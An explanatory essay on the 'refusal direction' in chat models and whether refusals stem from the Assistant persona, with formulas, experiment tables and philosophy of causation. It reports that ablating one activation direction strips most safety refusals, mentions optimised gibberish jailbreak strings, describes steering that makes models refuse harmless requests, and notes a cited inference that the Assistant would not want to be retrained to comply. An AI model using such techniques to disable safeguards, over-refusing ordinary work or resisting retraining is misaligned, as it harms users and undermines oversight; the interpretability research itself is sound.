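# The refusal direction in language models as an output of the Assistant's character

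## What the refusal direction is and what is meant by a model's character

A refusal direction is a direction in a chat model's internal activity along which requests the model refuses differ from requests it answers. When researchers remove the activity along this direction, most of the model's refusals disappear. When they add activity along it, the model also refuses harmless requests. Some people conclude that a chat model's harmlessness rests on one small mechanism and has little to do with the character the model displays in conversation. Other researchers explain the behaviour of chat models through that character, which they call the Assistant. On this view, a chat model refuses to write a blackmail letter for roughly the same reason a decent person in a novel would.

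One explanation is about a vector and the other about a persona, and it is not obvious that they conflict.

### Directions in the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. In Qwen2.5, for example, the vector has 1,536 entries in the 1.5-billion-parameter version and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version. At the start, the vector encodes little more than the token itself. It then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part works on each token alone. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

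A vector with 5,120 entries is a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Many researchers suspect that language models encode concepts as directions, so that sentiment or truth corresponds to how far the model's activity extends along a particular direction. Researchers can test this by changing the activity along that direction and checking whether the behaviour that depends on the concept also changes.

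A chat model is trained in two phases. In pre-training, it learns to predict how documents continue, and after this phase alone it may well continue a question with another question. In post-training, developers train it on dialogues, rewarding both useful answers and refusals of harmful requests. When a user sends the chat model a request, software wraps it in a template that puts a few marker tokens between the request and the reply. At those tokens, the model has processed the whole request but has not started its answer, so they are a natural place to look for whatever leads to a refusal.

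### The 2024 experiment

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied refusal in 13 chat models whose weights anyone can download. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. All are now several generations old.

For each model the team took 128 harmful instructions from public safety datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions such as putting a sentence into the negative. They recorded the residual stream at the marker tokens and averaged it over each set. Write $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$ for the activity on prompt $t$ at token position $i$ and layer $l$. The candidate direction for that position and layer is the difference between the two averages:

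$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Each combination of layer and marker token yields a candidate direction. To choose among them, the team measured how each one affected the model's tendency to refuse on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They selected the candidate whose removal most reduced refusal of harmful instructions, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless ones and that removing it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless ones. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might encode only the opening word of a typical refusal. In Llama-3 8B, the selected direction came from layer 12 of 32.

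A difference of averages picks up anything that separates the two sets of prompts, including topic and wording. The selection step then keeps the candidate that affects refusal, so the name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the vector might represent "harm" or "danger", or no concept with a simple name.

Two interventions test the effect of a direction. Ablation removes the part of the activity that lies along it. With $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ for the direction scaled to length one,

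$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}$$

The product $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}$ is a single number, the distance that the activity extends along the direction, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. In two dimensions, with the direction along the first axis, the point (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The team did this at every layer and every token, so that no later part of the network could pick the component up again. Steering adds a multiple of the direction instead:

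$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{r}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Arditi and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ and steered at all tokens, but only in the layer the direction came from. Steering shifts the activations by the same amount for every input, whereas ablation removes only the component they already have along the direction.

They then ran the models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering fraud, malware, harassment and seven other categories, and on 100 new harmless requests from Alpaca. One score recorded whether the answer contained a stock refusal phrase. Another came from Llama Guard 2, a separate model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe.

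Ablation suppressed refusal across the 13 models. In Llama-3 8B, the share of answers to harmful requests that contained a refusal phrase fell from 0.95 to 0.01, and the share that Llama Guard 2 rated safe fell from 0.97 to 0.15. The two scores can differ because an answer can be harmless without containing a refusal. For example, when asked for irrefutable proof that the Earth is flat, the ablated Llama-3 70B explained that the Earth is round. Steering with the refusal vector had the opposite effect and made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, asked for three benefits of yoga, replied that such information could be dangerous, and it refused to list some verbs, saying this would be "illegal and unethical". The added vector supplied none of those words; the model itself produced these absurd justifications to fit the refusal.

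Ablation did little damage to other abilities. Scores on tests of knowledge and arithmetic mostly stayed within the margin of error, although accuracy on TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions and conspiracy theories, fell in every model. The ablated Llama-3 8B would still repeat a standard refusal sentence when asked to, so ablation had not simply blocked certain phrases.

Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but some of their own data complicate that conclusion. They removed the direction from Llama-2 7B and tested the model on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, it gave harmful answers 79.9 percent of the time. With its default system prompt, a few paragraphs describing a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, it did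 so 22.6 percent of the time. The same prompt made no significant difference to the Qwen models, and the Llama-2 results varied a great deal from one system prompt to another, so it is hard to say which feature of the text was responsible for the drop.

In the same experiment, the eight attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B normally drew on the words of the instruction. This is consistent with a signal that depends on what the user asked for, but it doesn't show whether the computation also involves a representation of who is answering.

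### How far the word "single" holds

The basic finding also holds on newer models. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports an experiment on eight models in which extra wording at the end of a text made refusal more likely. Subtracting each model's own refusal direction undid between 41 and 92 percent of the rise, and adding it to the original text raised refusal by 0.04 to 0.39. Larger doses had larger effects. Random directions of the same length moved refusal by 0.02 at most, so the effect does not come from just any disturbance to the network. But in the Llama model, which had the 41 percent figure, more than half of the rise remained.

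Whether there is only one such direction is another matter. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dropped the averaging and let an optimisation procedure search for directions. It adjusted a vector step by step until adding the vector induced refusal, ablating it suppressed refusal, and ablation left the answers to harmless requests alone. They then searched for several mutually perpendicular vectors $\mathbf{b}_1, \dots, \mathbf{b}_N$ such that every mixture of them with non-negative weights would pass the same tests:

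$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \mathbf{b}_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{\mathbf{0}\}$$

Geometrically, this is a cone containing infinitely many directions. The search found cones of up to five dimensions in every model the team tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. In larger cones, the least effective directions were weaker.

The directions in a cone could still belong to a single mechanism, because a later layer can compute one direction from another even when the two are perpendicular. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one direction reduced the activity along a perpendicular one in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the activity's alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this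 condition and still affected refusal more than random vectors did, although each new one tended to have a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together suppressed refusal further, as one would expect if they belonged to separate mechanisms.

I would not want to count those mechanisms on this evidence.

The search trained every direction towards the same target responses, which Wollschläger and colleagues had generated using the original difference-of-means direction. They note that sharing targets may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

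Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, varied the reason for refusing by building 11 categories of prompts that a model might decline. Some are familiar safety cases, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others, unrelated to harm, are requests that lack necessary information, exceed the model's abilities, or treat the model as a human being. Each category gave a different direction. The usual measure of similarity between directions is the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Hate speech and help with crimes had a cosine of 0.92, but typical pairs lay between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to perpendicular.

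Steering along these different directions nevertheless had much the same effect. The test set held 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and the unsteered models refused half of each. Ablation told the directions apart far better, as some of the results of Joad and colleagues for Qwen-7B-Chat show:

| Source of the direction | Harmful prompts refused under steering | Harmless prompts refused under steering | Refusals of harmful prompts that ablation reversed |
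|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 96% | 100% | 73.5% |
| Help with crimes | 97% | 100% | 48.3% |
| Hate speech | 97% | 100% | 6.5% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 97% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Incomplete requests | 50% | 47% | 1.3% |

The similarity under steering is partly a ceiling effect, because differences between directions can't appear when a model refuses nearly everything. In this model, the direction for incomplete requests hardly changed the refusal rate. The ablation results are more informative because they show that a direction can be enough to produce refusals even if the model's ordinary refusals don't depend on it. A direction from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 87.1 percent of refusals in the same model, which suggests that the categories have something in common.

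The team used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite the model's internal activity as a sum of a few features, many of which a person can interpret. A small core of features recurred across the categories, and a long tail of others was specific to a subject or a style, such as legal disclaimers or brief expressions of confusion. The style carried over into the model's text. Steering along the direction for requests that humanise the model produced refusals that stressed that it is not human, while directions from some of the safety categories produced moral judgments.

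*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that mistaken refusals of harmless requests spread over more dimensions than refusals of harmful requests, so a single vector captures them less well.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) uses a case study of one small model, OLMo-2 1B, to explain why refusal is so concentrated. Refusals in training data tend to open with the same few words. Learning to produce those first words pushes the network repeatedly in similar directions, and these pushes account for the refusal direction. More varied openings spread the changes over more dimensions and made refusals harder to remove by ablation. If this holds for larger models, the direction is narrow because of how developers wrote the refusals, so its narrowness is poor evidence of how simple or complex the evaluation behind a refusal is.

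"The refusal direction" is still a fair name for a vector that strongly and repeatably affects whether a model refuses. But we can no longer safely assume that it is the only such vector, or that it contains everything that distinguishes one refusal from another.

### The Assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah set out a reasonably definite proposal about what a model's "character" means. It was published in February 2026 on the alignment blog of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They don't claim the idea is original, and they credit several earlier writers.

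The proposal starts from pre-training, where a network has to model the people in a story to predict how it continues. In one example, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A plausible next paragraph depends on what each of them knows and hopes for. The same applies to speeches, forum arguments and stories about robots. By the end of pre-training, the network can simulate many such characters, or personas. It can serve as a crude chatbot if someone gives it a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and lets it write the Assistant's lines.

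Post-training, on this account, refines the character who speaks those lines. The fuller statement of *the persona selection model* describes pre-training as producing a probability distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each training example then serves as evidence. If training rewards response $y$ to input $x$, the hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given that response gain weight, and the others lose it. The post puts this in words, but it has the form of Bayes' rule:

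$$P(\text{persona} \mid x, y) \;\propto\; P(y \mid x, \text{persona})\; P(\text{persona})$$

This explains some odd results. For example, training a model to write insecure code when nobody asked for it can lead the model to express hostility to humans in unrelated conversations. The hostility makes sense if the training examples are evidence about what sort of person would sabotage a user's program, rather than just a lesson about code.

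Marks, Lindsey and Olah distinguish the Assistant, which is a character, from the AI assistant, which is the whole system that people use. They consider it risky to attribute beliefs or values to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the character, as readers do with Hamlet. A model's character, in this sense, is the traits and values of the persona that the network enacts by default after post-training. This persona has a measurable counterpart inside the network called the Assistant Axis, a direction that runs from other personas towards the default Assistant.

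Marks and colleagues treat Claude's reluctance to answer harmful queries as a preference of the Assistant character, and they infer other preferences from it, such as not wanting to be retrained by developers to comply. If refusal were only a harm filter, there would be no reason to expect that second preference.

Under this proposal, post-training still leaves a distribution over personas rather than a single, consistent Assistant, and the conversation can shift that distribution. For instance, a prompt full of examples in which the Assistant complies with everything is strong evidence that this Assistant always complies. The network may also stop portraying the character or portray it badly. Marks and colleagues doubt the strictest version of the idea, in which training only updates this distribution.

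They leave open how much of a model's behaviour the persona explains. On one extreme view, the network has aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. People who hold this view call the network a "shoggoth", after a monster in horror fiction. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the simulation and has no aims of its own. Between these extremes, a simple routing mechanism might choose among personas in pursuit of a goal that none of them has. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, the shorter summary for general readers, adds that longer and more intensive post-training may make models less persona-like.

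In the relaxed form of the operating-system view, Marks and colleagues allow that training a model never to produce sexual content might work like a content filter on everything the simulated characters say. The refusal direction could be part of such a filter, or it could be how the Assistant's own unwillingness affects the text. Both possibilities are consistent with the persona selection model and with everything Arditi and colleagues measured.

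Activity along the refusal direction may carry the result of an evaluation made in the Assistant's character, or it may come from the request alone, with character acting only later, only during training, or not at all. In the first case, ablating the direction prevents a judgment the character has already made from affecting the response, and the two explanations of harmlessness are compatible.

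## Why a direction that controls refusal need not compete with character

One argument against attributing refusal to character is that if changing activity along one direction can switch refusal off or on, refusal depends on a small, detachable part of the network. On this view, a feature so easily removed must be superficial, so the model's values have little to do with it.

Arditi and colleagues make part of this argument when they write that their findings "underscore the brittleness of current safety fine-tuning methods". Their experiments support that claim, because brittleness means that refusal is easy to disable. The conclusion about character depends instead on what the network takes into account before it refuses. The word "surface" makes these two claims easy to confuse. If a committee sends all its decisions over one telephone line, cutting the line stops every decision from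 taking effect, however carefully the committee made it.

### The last step and what feeds it

A mediator is a state through which a cause produces its effect, and a source is whatever sets the mediator's value. Ablation and steering set that value from outside, so they show what follows from it but not what would have set it without the intervention. The word "mediated" in the title of Arditi and colleagues' paper is accurate, since a mediator normally has a cause of its own.

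Physiologists found the same distinction in reflexes. Charles Sherrington called the motor neuron, the nerve cell that makes a muscle contract, the "final common path" because many nerve routes converge on it. In a dog, an irritation on the shoulder makes the hind leg scratch, while pain in the foot makes the same leg pull back. Both reflexes use the motor neurons of the same flexor muscle at the hip. Destroying those neurons would abolish both reflexes, and stimulating them would bend the leg even if nothing touched the skin. The motor neurons are thus necessary and sufficient for the movement in much the same sense as the refusal direction is for refusal. An experimenter who studied only these neurons would not learn that one movement began at the shoulder and the other at the foot.

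Sherrington found the sources by experimenting on the skin. He stimulated two points on the shoulder several centimetres apart, each too weakly to cause scratching alone, and together they caused it. Numbing either point with a little cocaine stopped the scratching, which meant that both points contributed to the reflex.

The comparison with a motor neuron is imperfect because the refusal direction in Llama-3 8B comes from layer 12 of 32, so a good deal of computation follows it, and other directions can also affect refusal. It looks more like the intermediate common paths Sherrington described, where some routes converge before they reach the motor neuron.

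### Four accounts and a toy model

What, then, sets the activity along the refusal direction? There are at least four possible answers.

On the readout account, the network evaluates the request in the Assistant's character as it produces the response, and the refusal direction carries the result. On the harm-gate account, a narrow harm detector sets the direction without using character. On the expression-gate account, the network computes the refusal signal from the content of the request, and character later determines whether the model acts on it. On the training-origin account, character shaped the mechanism during training, but the network no longer uses character when it responds.

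Suppose a pharmacy turns away customers who ask for suspicious quantities of a medicine. On the readout account, the pharmacist judges each request by her own standards and locks the till when she objects. On the harm-gate account, the till locks by itself above a certain quantity. On the expression-gate account, a warning light comes on above that quantity, and the pharmacist chooses whether to heed it. On the training-origin account, the till locks by itself, but only because a conscientious pharmacist, now retired, chose the limit. In every version where the till locks, disabling the lock lets the sale through.

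A toy model makes the differences exact. Let $h = 1$ if the network recognises the request as harmful and $h = 0$ otherwise. Let $c = 1$ if the network is enacting its default Assistant and $c = 0$ if it is enacting a persona that does not care about harm. Write $r$ for the refusal signal, the activity along the refusal direction. Three of the accounts then become simple rules:

$$
\begin{aligned}
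\text{readout:}\quad & r = h \times c, && \text{refuse if } r = 1\\
\text{harm gate:}\quad & r = h, && \text{refuse if } r = 1\\
\text{expression gate:}\quad & r = h, && \text{refuse if } r = 1 \text{ and } c = 1
\end{aligned}
$$

Working through the cases gives these predictions:

| Situation | Readout | Harm gate | Expression gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, harmless request ($c=1, h=0$) | $r=0$, answers | $r=0$, answers | $r=0$, answers |
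| Assistant, harmful request ($c=1, h=1$) | $r=1$, refuses | $r=1$, refuses | $r=1$, refuses |
| Assistant, harmful request, signal removed | answers | answers | answers |
| Assistant, harmless request, signal added | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Other persona, harmful request ($c=0, h=1$) | $r=0$, answers | $r=1$, refuses | $r=1$, answers |
| Other persona, harmful request, signal restored to 1 | refuses | refuses | answers |

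The rows with $c = 1$ are a simplified version of the 2024 experiment, and the accounts predict the same results in all of them. Repeating the experiment on more models or with more prompts will therefore not distinguish the accounts. They give each observation the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and someone who thought the harm gate twice as plausible as the readout account beforehand should still think so afterwards.

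The three accounts make different predictions about what happens when the persona changes. Counting refusals can distinguish the harm gate, under which the model still refuses, from the other two, under which it answers. Distinguishing the readout account from the expression gate also requires measuring the signal, which is gone under the readout account but still present under the expression-gate account, where the model no longer acts on it. A second check is to restore the signal to the level it has when the default Assistant faces the same request. This brings refusal back under the readout account but makes no difference under the expression-gate account, because the persona disregards the signal.

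The training-origin account needs another variable. Let $t = 1$ if training gave the Assistant a character that objects to harm, and let $r = h \times t$. Once training has produced that character, $t$ stays at 1, so $r = h$, which matches the harm gate in every row of the table. The two accounts differ only when developers retrain the character. If they change $t$ to 0, the signal should disappear if the training-origin account is right, but survive if the harm-gate account is right and the new training doesn't change the harm detector.

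That condition is hard to meet, since retraining changes weights throughout the network. Conversely, a mechanism that character once shaped might persist after the character changes. A cleaner comparison would train two copies of one pre-trained network on the same examples of refusal but with different characters. This still would not separate the training-origin account from the readout account, because both predict a change after retraining. Separating them would also require changing the persona without changing the weights.

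Real networks may well mix these mechanisms. Suppose that a fraction $a$ of the signal depends on harm alone and the rest also requires the Assistant:

$$r = h\,[\,a + (1-a)\,c\,]$$

With $a = 1$ this is the harm gate, and with $a = 0$ it is the readout account. If $a = 0.4$, replacing the Assistant with an indifferent persona lowers the signal on a harmful request from 1 to 0.4. A model that refuses whenever the signal exceeds 0.5 then stops refusing, while a model with a threshold of 0.3 still refuses every time. Character contributes the same amount to the signal in both cases, so a refusal rate on its own can badly overstate or understate character's role. Refusal rates can also mislead when the persona changes only mildly. Even with $a = 0$, a shift that lowers $c$ from 1 to 0.7 leaves the signal at 0.7, so a model with a threshold of 0.5 still refuses.

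### When one explanation excludes another

Philosophers of mind have long debated a version of this dispute. A woman's arm goes up because she wants to wave, and also because certain neurons fire. If the firing is enough to move the arm, it is unclear what her wanting to wave contributes.

In *Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion*, Jaegwon Kim (1989) considered two events that each look sufficient for the same outcome and that always occur together as a matter of law. Kim found this position unstable. If each event is sufficient by itself, the outcome has more causes than it needs, and it is strange to suppose that this happens every time anybody acts. If the events can't occur apart, perhaps each is only part of a single cause. Kim argued that the tension goes away once we learn that the two are the same event or that one depends on the other. Kim's principle rules out only a second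 explanation that is both "complete and independent", as quoted in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*.

"The Assistant objected" and "the activity along the refusal direction was high" are two explanations of one refusal, and each account relates them differently. On the readout account, the signal depends on the objection, so the explanations describe successive parts of one causal chain and Kim's exclusion principle rules out neither. On the expression-gate account, they describe two parts of a joint cause. They are independent only on the harm-gate account, where the signal alone produces the refusal. We therefore can't use the exclusion principle to show that character plays no causal role. We must first know how character and the signal are related, and only experiments can settle that.

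In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo illustrates an idle cause with a scene from Ray Bradbury's novel *Dandelion Wine*. A boy named Douglas stands in a cupola at dawn and points at the town. Windows light up, the courthouse clock booms, and when he points east the sun rises. If this really happened, we would think Douglas deluded for believing he caused it, since the cogwheels would have sounded the clock anyway. On the harm-gate account, the Assistant's stated reasons have no more effect than Douglas's pointing. When it says "I won't help, because someone could get hurt," the detector has already guaranteed the refusal.

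A defender of the harm gate might argue that character plays no part in causing refusal even on the readout account. Steering makes the model refuse to list the benefits of yoga, though the Assistant presumably has no objection to doing so. After the signal is ablated, an objection is no longer enough to make the model refuse. In Yablo's terms, one candidate cause "screens off" another if the effect would still have occurred had the first been present without the second. On the readout account, the signal clearly screens off character.

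Yablo answers this kind of objection with an argument he finds in Bertrand Russell. Any cause that comes before its effect works through some intermediate event. Given the intermediate event, the earlier cause makes no further difference, and without it the earlier cause would not have been enough. If that disqualified a cause, nothing could ever cause anything later than itself. Yablo therefore rejects what he calls superproportionality, the demand that a real cause screen off every rival and be screened off by none. For rivals that occur at the same time, he estimates that if any one is as likely as not to screen off any other, the demand has a 56 percent chance of eliminating both candidates when there are two, and a 98 percent chance of eliminating all of them when there are five.

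Russell's argument applies to a network with almost no changes. The signal in layer 12 affects the output through the activity in layers 13 to 32 and then through the next-token probabilities. Someone who set those probabilities directly could produce a refusal without any activity along the refusal direction. So anyone who dismisses character because a later state screens it off has to dismiss the refusal direction too.

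### What to vary and what to hold fixed

Interventionist theories of causation offer a more practical test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives their root idea that if C causes E, manipulating C in the right way should change E. Woodward (2007) distinguishes a total cause from a direct cause. Testing whether character is a total cause of refusal means changing the character and letting everything after it respond. Testing whether it is a direct cause relative to the signal means changing the character while holding the signal fixed.

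In the toy model, with a harmful request, this gives a compact signature for each account:

| | Changing $c$ with $r$ free | Changing $c$ with $r$ held at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | refusal changes | refusal stays |
| Harm gate | refusal stays | refusal stays |
| Expression gate | refusal changes | refusal changes |

Ablation holds the signal at zero, so the toy model answers regardless of its character. The experiment therefore hides the influence of character, even though the result might seem to disprove that influence.

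Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, traces exclusion arguments to this kind of mistake, a wrong assumption about what to hold fixed. Woodward is concerned with a higher-level property and the lower-level property that realises it, where nobody can vary the first without changing the second. Character and the refusal signal are an easier case because, on the readout account, they are successive states and an experimenter can vary either one.

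The harder philosophical problem returns one step earlier in the causal chain, because a character is itself a pattern of activity in the network. Someone could accept that this activity sets the refusal signal and still argue that the vectors cause the refusal and the word "character" adds nothing to the explanation.

Yablo begins his reply to such a worry with a pigeon that has learned to peck at patches that are both red and round. The combination of redness and roundness is enough to make the pigeon peck, but it doesn't follow that the redness is irrelevant. Yablo holds that mental states relate to brain states roughly as being red relates to being red and round, and that a part still has its influence even though the whole contains it. He also proposes that a good candidate for the cause includes what the effect required and little more, a principle he calls proportionality. If many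 different patterns of activity would each amount to the Assistant's concern about harm, and the model would have refused under any of them, then the concern is a better candidate for the cause of the refusal than the particular pattern is.

This is contested. In *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation*, Menzies argues that Yablo's comparison is weaker than Yablo thought. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* also acknowledges that proportionality is controversial, but notes that Woodward's account of high-level causes relies on it.

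The readout account doesn't depend on most of that argument, since it requires only that activity belonging to the character makes a difference to the signal. But proportionality does give some reason to doubt that "character" is the right word for the cause. The Assistant may be curious, polite, fond of lists and unwilling to hurt people. If changing its concern for others changes the signal, but changing its curiosity or manners does not, then the proportionate cause is that concern rather than the whole personality. If the concern is then narrowed to a bare tendency to flag dangerous topics, the readout account becomes the harm gate account.

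### Why a small cosine does not show independence

The refusal direction and the Assistant Axis are vectors in the same space, and their cosine measures only the angle between them. Whether activity along one affects activity along the other depends on what the model's layers compute, so character and refusal could still be related even if the cosine is near 0.

Take three mutually perpendicular directions of length one: $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ for the Assistant's character, $\hat{\mathbf{g}}$ for recognised harm and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ for refusal. Suppose that one layer does the following:

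$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \max\!\big(0,\; \hat{\mathbf{a}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x} + \hat{\mathbf{g}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x} - 1\big)\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

The term $\hat{\mathbf{a}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}$ is the toy model's $c$, and $\hat{\mathbf{g}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}$ is its $h$. If both are 1, the layer adds $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ unit along the refusal direction. If either is 0, it adds nothing. This is the readout rule $r = h \times c$, which a single artificial neuron of a common type can compute. Switching off the character therefore switches off the refusal signal, even though every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.

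Chance also produces small cosines in a large space. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of around $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 0.014 for 5,120 dimensions. The baseline may be higher in practice because real activity is less evenly spread than random vectors. Either way, two directions being nearly perpendicular is weak evidence of anything.

The readout account is easier to test when the cosine between the character direction and the refusal direction is small. Suppose the cosine were 0.6. Steering by one unit along the character direction would then also add 0.6 units along the refusal direction, without any layer computing anything. If the model refused more, the experimenter could not tell whether a change of character had led to the refusals or the added vector simply contained some of the refusal direction.

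The only way to find out whether activity along one direction affects activity along the other is to change the first and measure the second in later layers, as Wollschläger and colleagues did for perpendicular refusal directions.

### Where the explanations do compete

Refusal can work through this direction while the Assistant refuses because it objects to harm. These two claims conflict if harm detection alone sets the direction, as the harm gate account holds and the readout account denies. The difference matters in practice when a model drifts into a callous persona but still recognises harm. If the harm gate account is right, the model should keep refusing whatever it recognises as harmful, whereas if the readout account is right, its refusals weaken.

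The clearest evidence against the readout account would be a refusal signal that stays at its usual strength on a harmful request after a thorough change of persona, while the network still represents the request as harmful. In that case, character does not set the signal, and the readout account is wrong for that model. The harm gate or the training-origin account would explain the result if the model still refuses, and the expression gate would explain it if the model answers. The harm representation needs checking because a new persona might also change how the network represents the request, and a fall in recognised harm would lower the signal on every account.

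Interchange patching is a more direct test. An experimenter runs the same harmful request under two personas and copies the activations that represent character from one run into the other. If the readout account is right, the refusal signal should change to match the copied character. If the signal depends only on the harm representation, the account is wrong.

The readout account also requires the network to represent who is speaking at an earlier layer or token than the one where the refusal signal reaches full strength, because character cannot influence a signal that is already complete. If restoring the signal under another persona regularly fails to bring refusals back, then character has an effect after the signal. The readout account would then be incomplete at best, since character might both influence the signal and determine whether the model acts on it.

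These tests are of little use unless researchers can measure character separately from refusal. If they define the Assistant as the persona that refuses harmful requests, every loss of refusal counts as a loss of the Assistant, and the readout account becomes true by definition. They have to measure $c$ from something else, such as how the model describes itself, how it behaves in conversations that raise no question of harm, or where its activity lies on an Assistant Axis built from such conversations.

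The account can also be made unfalsifiable in a subtler way. In *the persona selection model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah discuss nonsense strings that researchers have optimised to make models comply with harmful requests. They doubt that gibberish makes the network simulate an Assistant who is more willing to help. They suggest that the string exploits a bug, so that the network still simulates the Assistant, but badly, as if someone had got the author of a story drunk. Once the reply has opened with an agreeable phrase, the network continues it as the reply of an Assistant who is complying.

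Ablation might work in a similar way, by keeping the Assistant's objection out of the text so that the reply opens helpfully and the later sentences follow from the opening. A cheerful tone throughout the reply would then not show that there was no objection at the start. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but a defender of the readout account could use it to dismiss every unwelcome result as bad portrayal. Researchers can prevent that by deciding beforehand which manipulations count as changes of character. An instruction to play a ruthless smuggler would count if independent measures confirm that the persona has changed, and a string of gibberish would not. If the smuggler's refusal signal then matches the Assistant's on the same request, the readout account fails the test.

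## What the refusal decision takes into account in four open models

The accounts disagree about what determines the activity along the refusal direction. One test is to change the information a model has about a request and see whether the refusal signal changes. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied this in four open-weight models: OLMo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. Chat models represent much about right and wrong besides whether a request is dangerous, and Reblitz-Richardson wanted to know how much of it affects the refusal signal. Refusal looks like a filter if only a crude sense of harm affects the signal, and more like a judgment if wider moral understanding does too, though that would not yet make it look like the judgment of any particular character.

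### Moral content, harm and the decision token

The moral subspace comes from the same kind of subtraction as the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson took morally loaded and neutral texts from three collections: short stories about people's actions, fables, and everyday moral statements. In one illustrative pair, the moral text describes a driver who stops to help a fallen cyclist, and the neutral text describes a driver who slows down behind a cyclist and waits for the light. Subtracting the average activity on neutral texts from the average on moral texts gave one direction per collection. The three directions partly overlap, and together they span a three-dimensional subspace of OLMo-3's 4,096-dimensional activity at layer 16.

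The harm direction is the average difference in activations between harmful requests and matched harmless ones. Reblitz-Richardson measured it at the position of the user's instruction, following Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

The refusal direction comes from one of the marker tokens before the reply, which Reblitz-Richardson calls the decision token. So does a judgment direction, which separates the activity before an approving moral judgment from the activity before a disapproving one. Activity at this token uses few dimensions. The participation ratio estimates how many, from the variances $\lambda_i$ along the main directions of variation:

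$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The ratio is 10 when variation is spread equally across ten directions, and near 1 when one direction dominates. In the four models, it ranges from 8.6 to 14.7 at the decision token.

This channel is too narrow for the obvious geometric test, which measures how much of the refusal direction lies inside the moral subspace. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tried the test on directions known to be moral. At OLMo-3's decision token, their overlap with the moral subspace was between 0.40 and 0.47, while the top 5 percent of random directions exceeded 0.557. Because the test did not separate known moral directions from random ones, it could not show that refusal lacks moral content, so Reblitz-Richardson used interventions instead.

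### Patching between matched requests

Interchange patching, which copies activity from one run into another, works for any pair of inputs, not only two personas. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) illustrates this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, reading film reviews. The paper measures a patch's effect by how far it shifts the odds that the model answers "terrible" rather than "great".

Copying the whole state at some point in the network shows that something there matters. To find out what, the experimenter copies only the part that lies in a chosen subspace. Let $\mathbf{h}_b$ be the state in the run under study and $\mathbf{h}_s$ the state in the run that supplies the activity. If the columns of $P$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, the patched state is

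$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}_b + P P^{\mathsf{T}}(\mathbf{h}_s - \mathbf{h}_b)$$

With $\mathbf{h}_b = (3, 4)$, $\mathbf{h}_s = (5, 1)$ and the first axis as the subspace, the patched state is (5, 4).

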